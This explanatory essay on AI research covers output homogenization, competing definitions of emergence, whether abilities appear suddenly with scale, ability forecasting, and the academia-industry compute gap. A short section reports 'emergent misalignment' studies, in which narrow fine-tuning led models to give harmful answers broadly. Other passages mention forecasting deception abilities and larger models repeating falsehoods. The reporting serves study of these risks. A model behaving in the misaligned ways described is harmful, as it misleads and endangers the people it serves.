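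The critics also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. They found no real second group, and the river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. These results don't make the models look more original. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried, and they could reliably get more varied answers by changing the prompt. Users can therefore reduce the problem without waiting for developers to train different models.

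Neither team compared the models with people, who also often compare time to a river. According to Kim and colleagues, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did make such a comparison and found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. The similarity between models therefore seems real, though smaller than the first scores suggested.

### What nobody has measured in real markets

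Researchers have studied benchmarks, commercial services that label data, and simulated employers, but the most important evidence is still missing. In a 2025 review of the field, Kim and colleagues described studies of several real firms using the same algorithm as "relatively unexplored". Researchers did not know how many qualified people had failed to get a job, a loan or a college place because the institutions they applied to relied on the same model.

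A researcher testing this in hiring would need to know which employers use which models, and companies rarely disclose this. Even employers with the same vendor may have different systems if the vendor customizes them, and recruiters may overrule the scores. The researcher would also have to follow the same applicants across employers, which Bommasani and colleagues warn may be impossible for privacy reasons. Comparing rejection rates for whole groups is easier, but in the census experiment this hid most of the effect. Someone would also have to judge which applicants deserved an interview, and employers can reasonably disagree about that.

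Employers have little reason to help applicants whom every company rejects. As Toups and colleagues point out, a company usually can't see whom its competitors reject, and nobody is responsible for a person they all reject. New York City law requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but if each audit covers only one employer's tool, every employer could pass even if they all rejected the same people.

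## What did academics mean by "emergence" in 2021?

Emergence, the Stanford report's other main idea, was harder to study than homogenization because researchers used the word for at least four different claims. It could mean that training had produced a behavior nobody had programmed, or that a new kind of behavior had appeared as developers increased something, such as a model's size. It could also mean that nobody could have predicted an ability, or that large models had an ability that small ones lacked. An ability can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, but writers often combined several in a single sentence.

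### Behavior that nobody wrote

Bommasani and colleagues define emergence as behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", meaning that training produced it rather than a person specifying it. For example, the way a program treats the word "dull" in film reviews is emergent if a learning algorithm set the word's weight, but not if a programmer wrote a rule for it. By this definition nearly all machine learning is emergent, and the report treats emergence as a matter of degree.

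The report describes in-context learning (doing new tasks from a prompt alone) as a surprising result of scale that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". This goes beyond the report's own definition of emergence by adding claims about scale and about what people expected.

Rogers and Luccioni pointed out that even "not trained for" is ambiguous. It could mean that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability, or only that the developers didn't know the relevant data was there. The two argued that nobody had shown the first for any ability of a language model, because researchers had no way to find all the training text a model might have learned it from. ChatGPT could produce plausible chess moves, for example, but the web is full of chess transcripts. This is a good objection to the idea that models gain abilities without relevant training data,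 but it doesn't affect the report's basic definition, because nobody wrote the rules that a model learns from chess transcripts.

### "More Is Different"

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different definition in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, an October 2021 reply to the report. He thought the report had described self-organizing systems, whose parts fall into an order that nobody imposed. Such systems tend to produce emergent behavior, but he used "emergence" to mean a qualitative change that results from changing a quantity, as when a small rise in temperature can turn ice into water.

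The idea comes from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that scientists cannot work out how a large collection of particles behaves just by extrapolating from a few of them. New properties appear at each level of complexity, from physics through chemistry and biology to the social sciences, and each level needs research of its own.

Steinhardt gave more examples of emergence in a blog post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. Ten thousand cars might get through a stretch of highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 at once could take over an hour. Some of his examples are gradual, such as more people being able to specialize in work other than farming as communities grew larger and denser. He kept "phase transition" for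 sharp changes, so emergence in his sense is often sudden but does not have to be.

His most striking example from AI was the ability to do arithmetic, which he said had appeared in GPT-3 over only a 30-fold increase in size. Brown and colleagues had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. The version with 6.7 billion parameters could hardly ever add two three-digit numbers, while the largest, 26 times as big, usually could.

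The quantity can also be the length of training. In 2021, Power and colleagues trained small networks on artificial mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps, a network answered its practice problems perfectly but got almost every new problem wrong. Its accuracy on new problems suddenly began to rise at around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million, although the network stayed the same size.

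Steinhardt sometimes mixed his definition with the report's. A week after the post about uranium and traffic, he described emergent capabilities in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) as ones "not explicitly designed or intended, simply as a result of scaling".

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, were concerned with forecasting. The authors, who worked at Anthropic, began with a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The lower the probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next, the higher its loss. Averaged over a wide range of text, the loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters in the right proportions. It roughly follows a power law,

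L = aC⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and researchers estimate a and b from smaller models. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, so a company can estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

The company can't use the formula to predict what the model will be able to do. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. On a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, where guessing would score 25%, the smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30% and the largest scored 60%.

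Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 possible answers has a loss of about 7 on each (the natural logarithm of 1,000), while a model that is always certain and right has a loss of 0. Going from random guessing to perfect addition would therefore lower the average loss across all words by only about 0.00007, so a developer who watched only the average would see almost no change.

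A model can also surprise people without any jump in performance, because it may have an ability that nobody knows about until someone writes the right prompt. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, fine-tuned GPT-3 to tell adventure stories, but players found they could get it to discuss anything.

An ability is emergent in this sense if no one could have predicted it from what they knew beforehand. Whether it qualifies depends on the forecaster as well as the model, and can change when someone finds a better way to predict.

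### Absent in small models, present in large ones

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew on Steinhardt and Anderson for a narrower definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Bommasani and Liang were among the co-authors. According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, this definition became the most common one in academic work on language models.

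Wei and colleagues plotted scores against the compute used in training. They counted an ability as emergent if models did no better than random guessing up to some scale and much better above it. One task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Plot", for example, has different meanings in "the plot of a film" and "a plot of land". The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions, as BERT does. But Google's PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

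The same ability can appear at different scales in different models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that emergent abilities can't be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models' performance. This is true of the scores plotted in the paper, because a flat line doesn't show where it will start to rise. But the conclusion rules out only one method of prediction, and other researchers soon questioned whether many of the jumps were as sudden as they looked.

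### Is in-context learning emergent?

Steinhardt, like the report, used in-context learning as an example of emergence. Whether it qualifies depends on the definition of emergence and on how researchers measure in-context learning.

| Meaning of "emergent" | Test | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Induced by training (Bommasani and colleagues) | Did training produce it without anyone writing it? | Yes |
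| Qualitative change from varying a quantity (Steinhardt) | Does more of something produce a new kind of behavior? | Yes, as training goes on; less clearly as models grow |
| Unpredictable (Ganguli and colleagues) | Did forecasters have no way to see it coming? | Not for the general trend, but yes for some particular tasks |
| Absent in small models, present in large ones (Wei and colleagues) | Do scores stay at chance and then rise well above it? | For some tasks only |

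Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found a mechanism that probably accounts for much of in-context learning, at least in small models. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came next there. If a story has already mentioned "Ms. Okafor", the next "Ms." makes "Okafor" more likely. Nobody programmed this procedure, but training rewards it because using earlier text improves a model's predictions.

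Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model they studied with more than one layer, this advantage grew suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. In-context learning is therefore emergent in Steinhardt's sense with respect to the amount of training. But after that sudden growth, the advantage was about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicted tokens better throughout the text.

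Scores on particular tasks are different. GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers after seeing a few examples is emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition. Its ability to answer trivia questions under the same conditions improved smoothly with model size, so they did not count it as necessarily emergent.

The report's claim that nobody had anticipated in-context learning is also too strong. GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of it. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability would improve greatly with scale, and they trained GPT-3 to test this. Performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly as models grew.

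### Older meanings of emergence

Philosophers and scientists had argued about emergence since the 1870s. Rogers and Luccioni describe the broad idea in philosophy as a whole that depends on its parts but differs from them in kind. A tornado consists of dust and debris, but a meteorologist can understand tornadoes without studying particles. Rogers and Luccioni thought large language models were emergent in this sense, but that most neural networks were too, including a simple classifier of reviews.

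*Emergence* (2025), a review by the physicist McKenzie, also takes novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has properties its parts lack. It treats unpredictability, sudden change and self-organization as separate characteristics that researchers have associated with emergence, whereas AI researchers often conflated them.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a stricter standard from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. They say a system shows emergence when a simpler, higher-level description is enough to predict what it does. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. They think this is what Anderson meant by "different", and emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change.

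Krakauer and colleagues find trained systems a hard case. Piezoelectricity, the voltage a quartz crystal produces when squeezed, is clearly emergent because it arises from many simple atoms and nobody aimed for it. But a language model takes in huge amounts of structured information from text, and training adjusts each of its parameters. If training has in effect programmed a behavior, they would hardly call it emergent. This almost reverses the Stanford definition, under which a behavior is emergent *because* training produced it.

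Krakauer and colleagues think test scores cannot settle the question, and they want evidence of a simpler organization inside the network. One possible example is a transformer that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal picture of the board. But they see only weak evidence that it used this picture to choose legal moves, and other researchers described what it had learned as a large "bag of heuristics". Induction heads are arguably a better example. They follow a compact rule, and when Olsson and colleagues disabled them in small models, most of the in-context learning disappeared.

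This standard is useful for understanding how models work, but less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. A model that writes malware using many messy rules of thumb could do as much harm as one with a coherent internal theory of computer security.

### Which meanings imply that risks cannot be foreseen?

Steinhardt based warnings about future AI systems on emergence, and others also saw it as a reason to expect surprises. The four meanings of the word support that expectation to different degrees.

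If emergence only means that training produced a behavior, developers cannot learn everything about a model by reading its code, but they can still test the model before anyone uses it. For example, a film website can measure how often its classifier mislabels reviews without knowing why the classifier gives "dull" a certain weight.

A qualitative change can be predictable too. Ice always melts at the same temperature under normal pressure, and physicists worked out that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction before anyone built a bomb. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the training time before an induction head appeared in a simplified transformer grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length made it take about four times as long. Their formula applies to a minimal task, and nobody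 can yet calculate when a commercial model will learn to hack.

Wei and colleagues' definition supports a more specific warning, that a safety test on a small model may miss an ability that a larger one will have. But the definition doesn't depend on whether an ability is harmful, and risks can grow without being emergent in this sense. For example, Wei and colleagues cite a test on which GPT-3 models repeated common human falsehoods more often as they got larger.

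Only the claim about unpredictability directly implies that people will fail to foresee a risk, and even that depends on the prediction methods they have. Emergence in the complexity-science sense makes prediction easier, because a few high-level quantities can replace many details.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 researchers began using the word in another way, in the term "emergent misalignment". *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that researchers fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also became misaligned on unrelated subjects. It gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about matters such as power and society, though it could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Other researchers got similar results by training models on bad medical or risky financial advice.

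Here "emergent" means that bad behavior spreads from a narrow subject to many others. This doesn't require a larger model or a threshold in size. The usage fits the Stanford definition, since nobody trained the model to behave badly on the other subjects, but almost everything a neural network does also fits that definition.

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but it may be partly predictable. Before the narrow fine-tuning, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the numbers that models computed internally as they read the test questions. From these numbers they could predict, to some extent, how misaligned the answers to each question would be after the fine-tuning.

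## Do new abilities really appear suddenly as models grow?

As language models have grown, they have gone from useless to competent at many tasks, and researchers still disagree about how sudden the change is. Some of the jumps come from scoring that marks an answer wrong unless every part is right, but others remain under finer measures. Since about 2024, researchers have focused more on predicting abilities before training the models that have them, and their methods have improved considerably.

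### The evidence for sudden gains

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected examples from the main model families of 2022. Much of their evidence came from BIG-bench, a crowdsourced collection of more than 200 tests, ranging from unscrambling words to answering questions in Persian. The table gives some of the thresholds they reported. In the last two rows, the threshold is the model size at which writing out the steps began to help.

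| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
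| Adding eight-digit numbers, with written steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Math word problems, with written steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do arithmetic that GPT-3 began to manage with 13 billion. The size needed for an ability also fell as methods improved. One team found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion, but another team soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion.

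Two of the authors then sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by looking at the curves. They judged 67 tasks, about a third, to be emergent, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Scores on 58 tasks improved smoothly, no model beat chance on 45, and the other 40 fitted none of these patterns. "Near chance" has no exact boundary, so other judges might have drawn it elsewhere. The authors found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and arithmetic, the best-known example, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. They suggested that the 45 flat tasks, which included sudoku and Python programming, might be the next to emerge.

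### How steady progress can look like a jump

The best-known objection also came from Stanford. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the NeurIPS conference.

Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

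| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

If researchers score addition by counting wrong digits, they see steady progress as models grow, but if they give credit only for perfect answers, they see almost none at first and then a steep rise. A small test can also hide early progress. A model that gets a quarter of its digits right will produce about one perfect answer in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums.

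To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's loss on each token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N. The chance of a correct token is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c and α are constants and α is negative, so p rises smoothly toward 1 as N grows. An answer of L tokens is completely right with probability p^L and has L(1 − p) wrong tokens on average. The authors acknowledged that a model's errors are not really independent, but the curves from this formula looked much like the published ones.

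"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. The researchers had the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the improvement was smooth. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

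For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues relied mostly on published scores. An automatic screen found possible emergence under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Berti and colleagues object that the screen's cutoff was very strict, but a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand gave almost the same result, with emergence under four metrics. More than 92% of the cases on that list used one of two all-or-nothing scores, multiple-choice accuracy or an exact match with the expected text. That share would be less striking if most tasks used those scores anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, using tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives to each option.

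Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by testing three tasks with scores that give partial credit, and they still found jumps. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two of the usual partial-credit scores, BLEU and a version of ROUGE, also change sharply when the error rate on each token changes only slightly. BLEU, for example, can give zero to an answer that shares no run of four words with the expected one.

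They also produced "emergent abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. In another experiment, networks that got steadily better at recognizing handwritten characters seemed to make a leap when they got credit only for naming several in a row correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in language models.

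Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper concludes more cautiously that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### What the objection leaves standing

In practice, people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a payment to an account number with four correct digits out of five goes to the wrong person. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy, where the measure that matters may itself be all-or-nothing. For someone who needs correct sums, a rise from 3% to 77% is a real change, even if accuracy on individual digits improved steadily. But a developer who had measured that accuracy could have anticipated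 the rise.

A stronger reply is that some jumps remain when researchers change the metric. Snell and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, and still found jumps on MMLU and a test of common sense. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark.

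Du and colleagues also pointed out that a better Brier score does not always mean more ability. On a question with four options, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and puts all its confidence in a random option scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. If it gives every option 25% instead, it scores

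0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The model has halved its score by giving less extreme probabilities, but it still can't identify any of the right answers. A similar effect may explain part of LaMDA's smooth progress. Wei and colleagues had found that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, while the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only at a certain model size. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection is therefore convincing for long sums, but less so for multiple-choice exams.

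### Training loss instead of size

Size may also be the wrong measure to plot abilities against. LLaMA-13B, a Meta model, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less compute, because its developers had trained it on more and better text. Du and colleagues suspected that ability depends on how well a model has learned to predict text, regardless of its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on twelve benchmarks at intervals during training.

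Models with the same training loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. The threshold was almost the same for all four, even though they differed in language and answer type. Another 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on less text, followed the same curves but never scored above chance on those four.

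Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. The link to loss explains why the parameter count at which an ability appears differs so much between model families. It also poses a problem for laws that identify dangerous models by training compute, because two models trained with the same compute can have different losses. But the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, so a regulator could not use it as a general warning level.

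### The same model with a different random seed

Most published curves show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

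At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size could get a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on luck. The one real threshold was a minimum size below which no network succeeded, and it was well below the size at which most of them did.

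The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, which is evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump. They also found the split in a language model. Training one from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they erased part of a finished model with half a billion parameters and retrained it from 80 random starts, on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When those questions made up 10% of the mix, some of the models scored at least the 25% expected from guessing, while others scored almost zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. A version three times as large consistently did about as well as guessing or better. The sudden gain was mostly in the ability to take a multiple-choice test, and much less in the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

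Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the networks. They used Pythia, a set of open language models trained ten times at each size from different random seeds, and measured when each run learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though at unpredictable times.

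In each run, the probability of the right answer rose sharply just as several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use, learned to select the right ones. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before it. That version could then do most of what the later one could. This jump was a real change in the network, and no choice of metric would have made it look gradual.

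Chance affects some abilities more than others. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that induction heads, which copy what followed a word earlier in a text, formed at nearly the same point in training with each of three random seeds. A formula based on the batch size and the length of the training texts predicted that point well. But three seeds is a small sample, and all of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones. Companies can't afford to train their largest model many times to measure how much the results depend on chance.

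### Predicting abilities before training

OpenAI had some early success forecasting GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, according to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Results on individual problems were less regular.

Such regularity may be the exception. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a simple, predictable curve. On others, scores got worse as models improved, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. Two research groups could get differently shaped curves from the same test of common sense because they had set it up differently. The standard for a predictable curve is strict,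 since a curve that starts flat counts as irregular even if a more complicated formula would fit it.

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, were more optimistic. They fitted the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On twelve benchmarks, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute and were off by 2 percentage points on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar error across 66 tasks from a neural network that had learned from the records of past training runs. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. They could extend a curve that had begun to rise, which is no help with an ability that no model has shown yet.

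Snell and colleagues studied that harder case. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and in even weaker models with more training examples. They fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and recorded the loss at which scores began to rise. From this they estimated the point at which a model without fine-tuning, given only a few examples in its prompt, should begin to succeed. In some cases they could predict this for models trained with up to four times as much compute, though the next generation of a commercial model may use much more than that.

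The longest forecast so far came from Stanford in November 2026. The team included Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had both co-written the 2022 paper on emergent abilities. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made tests easier by degrees so that even weak models would get some answers right, for example by showing the model a worked solution with half the words hidden. Without hints, models in one family scored close to zero on GSM8K until they had used about 10²² operations. With half the words visible, every model above 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored more than 7%.

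More help turned out to raise scores in much the same way as more compute, so one formula could describe both. In its simplest form it is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the training compute, H is the amount of help, the βs are constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted a version of this to small models at every level of help and then set H to zero to predict how a large model would do unaided.

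The best forecast used a different kind of help, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer. Based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, it came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% that a model with a thousand times as much compute scored on GSM8K. The standard method missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. These tests predicted the scores of large models that already existed, but they show that later performance can be predicted even when current scores are near zero.

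### Suddenness, surprise and risk

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The question probably has no single answer. Models improve gradually at long sums when scored by the number of correct digits, but the Pythia models suddenly learned to continue a sequence.

For safety, being able to predict a new ability matters more than whether it appears suddenly, because a developer can prepare for a sudden change if it knows one is coming. Gradual change can still surprise a developer that hasn't measured it, especially since companies train only a few sizes of model, with large gaps between them. GPT-3's largest version was more than 13 times the size of the next one down, so even a smooth trend could bring a big change from one model to the next.

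Prediction has improved most for tasks with clear questions and known solutions, such as school mathematics. Snell and colleagues also list deception and help with biological weapons among the abilities that policymakers need to anticipate. Experts could write worked solutions for some technical steps in making a weapon, though the solutions would have to stay secret. It is much harder to say what a graded test of deception would contain, or what would count as a hint.

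Even a good forecast of a model's abilities from pretraining can be too low, because developers train the model further afterward. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can change performance substantially with no change in pretraining compute, often by bringing out abilities the model already had. Developers therefore also have to test the finished model, including for abilities they predicted it would lack.

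## How far behind industry were universities in computing power?

Most academics could afford to train only small models, so it mattered a great deal to them whether small models can show what large ones will do. In 2021 hardly any university could have trained a model like GPT-3, and companies' lead in computing power has grown enormously since. Universities also lacked engineering knowledge that the companies had not published, but outsiders have found that knowledge easier to acquire than computing power.

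### The shift into industry

Bommasani and colleagues observed in the Stanford report that almost all the work of building foundation models had been done by large companies, like Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Huawei, and startups, like OpenAI. The one notable exception was the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

They thought this mattered because companies and universities have different incentives. They expected technology companies to neglect poor people, just as drug companies do little research on malaria because many of the people who need the medicine can't pay for it. A university also has lawyers, economists and ethicists who could influence a model's design from the start instead of auditing it afterward.

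The shift into industry was also reversing a trend toward openness. In the 2010s AI researchers had increasingly published their code and data, and free software such as PyTorch made it easy to build on other people's work. But OpenAI had not released GPT-3, or even the text it used to train GPT-2, and most researchers lacked both the computing power and the engineers to train a model like BERT themselves.

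Bommasani and colleagues thought smaller models could help university researchers answer some questions but not others. Because loss falls along a regular curve as a model grows, a researcher comparing two ways of cleaning training text can try both on small models and extend the curves. But a researcher can't study how GPT-3 learns a new task from a few examples by using a model that can't do it. They wrote that "scale is needed to even ask the right questions" for abilities that had appeared only in large models.

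Academics could also study finished models that companies had released, as many did with BERT. Bommasani and colleagues called BERT a "somewhat arbitrary" choice for so much research to depend on. Foundation models might need a very different design to be safe and fair, and finding one would take many experiments at large scale.

### Stanford's attempt to copy GPT-3

Christopher Ré's proposal to build a model like GPT-3 at Stanford became a project called Mistral, unrelated to the French AI company. Christopher Potts recalled in the 2022 Stanford podcast that OpenAI's attitude at an earlier meeting was that Stanford should be able to build GPT-3 because OpenAI had. The team decided to reproduce GPT-2 as a warm-up. Rishi Bommasani said this took six or seven months, and in April 2022 the team was still working on the largest version.

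The team trained the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, without trouble. At the next size, 355 million, some training runs crashed. Numbers inside the network suddenly grew out of control and its predictions became useless. Even this model was about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. The team later realized that the smallest version would have crashed too if they had trained it longer.

Stanford CRFM explained the cause in an August 2021 post. To save memory and time, developers do most of the arithmetic of training with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The usual 16-bit format has no way to represent a number above 65,504. In a transformer's attention step, the network scores how relevant one word is to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Suppose each list has 64 entries. If every entry is 10, the sum is

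64 × 10 × 10 = 6,400

which fits easily. If training pushes the entries up to 40, the sum is

64 × 40 × 40 = 102,400

which is too large, so the computer records it as infinity and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

Other researchers advised the team to adjust settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, but nothing worked. The team then read the code that Nvidia and EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had published for training their own models. EleutherAI's code used a Google library that, by default, did this one multiplication in 32 bits. Nvidia's code did the same and also shrank one of the two lists, by a larger factor in deeper layers. Stanford adopted both fixes and could then train the 355-million-parameter model reliably, although the team suspected that some of the finished runs had hidden flaws.

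The solution took little code, and several developers already used it, but it was not widely known. The GPT-3 paper doesn't mention what numerical precision OpenAI used. Bommasani said that every group he talked to had its own tricks and, for reasons he couldn't see, left them out of its papers. Each tenfold increase in size seemed to bring a new problem. When Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model became unstable, its developers went back to a saved copy, changed the order of the data and carried on. Nobody could explain very well why this helped. More money would have let Stanford run more experiments, but the team would still have had to discover these tricks or learn them from others.

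Such knowledge spreads once people publish it. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, Thomas (2025), a hobbyist, described training a model of GPT-2's smallest design on a single desktop graphics card. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) reported that by July 2026 some of his models predicted text better than OpenAI's original from seven years earlier, though they did worse after he fine-tuned them to follow instructions.

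### EleutherAI

EleutherAI started in July 2020 to make a public copy of GPT-3. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the group's early members wanted anyone to be able to use and study such a model, so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside a company. Most were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They worked on the chat service Discord, where anyone could read the discussions and join in. Members usually tried an idea on their own, recruited others if it looked promising, and then asked to use the group's shared computing power.

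In 2021 the volunteers at EleutherAI released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and took 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, about a twentieth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B* reports an accuracy of 69.7% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. OpenAI's GPT-3 model of about the same size scored 70.3%, and the largest GPT-3 scored 76.2%. Stanford was still struggling with a far smaller model at the time. EleutherAI's next model, GPT-NeoX, had 20 billion parameters and was the largest English language model available to the public when it came out in 2022.

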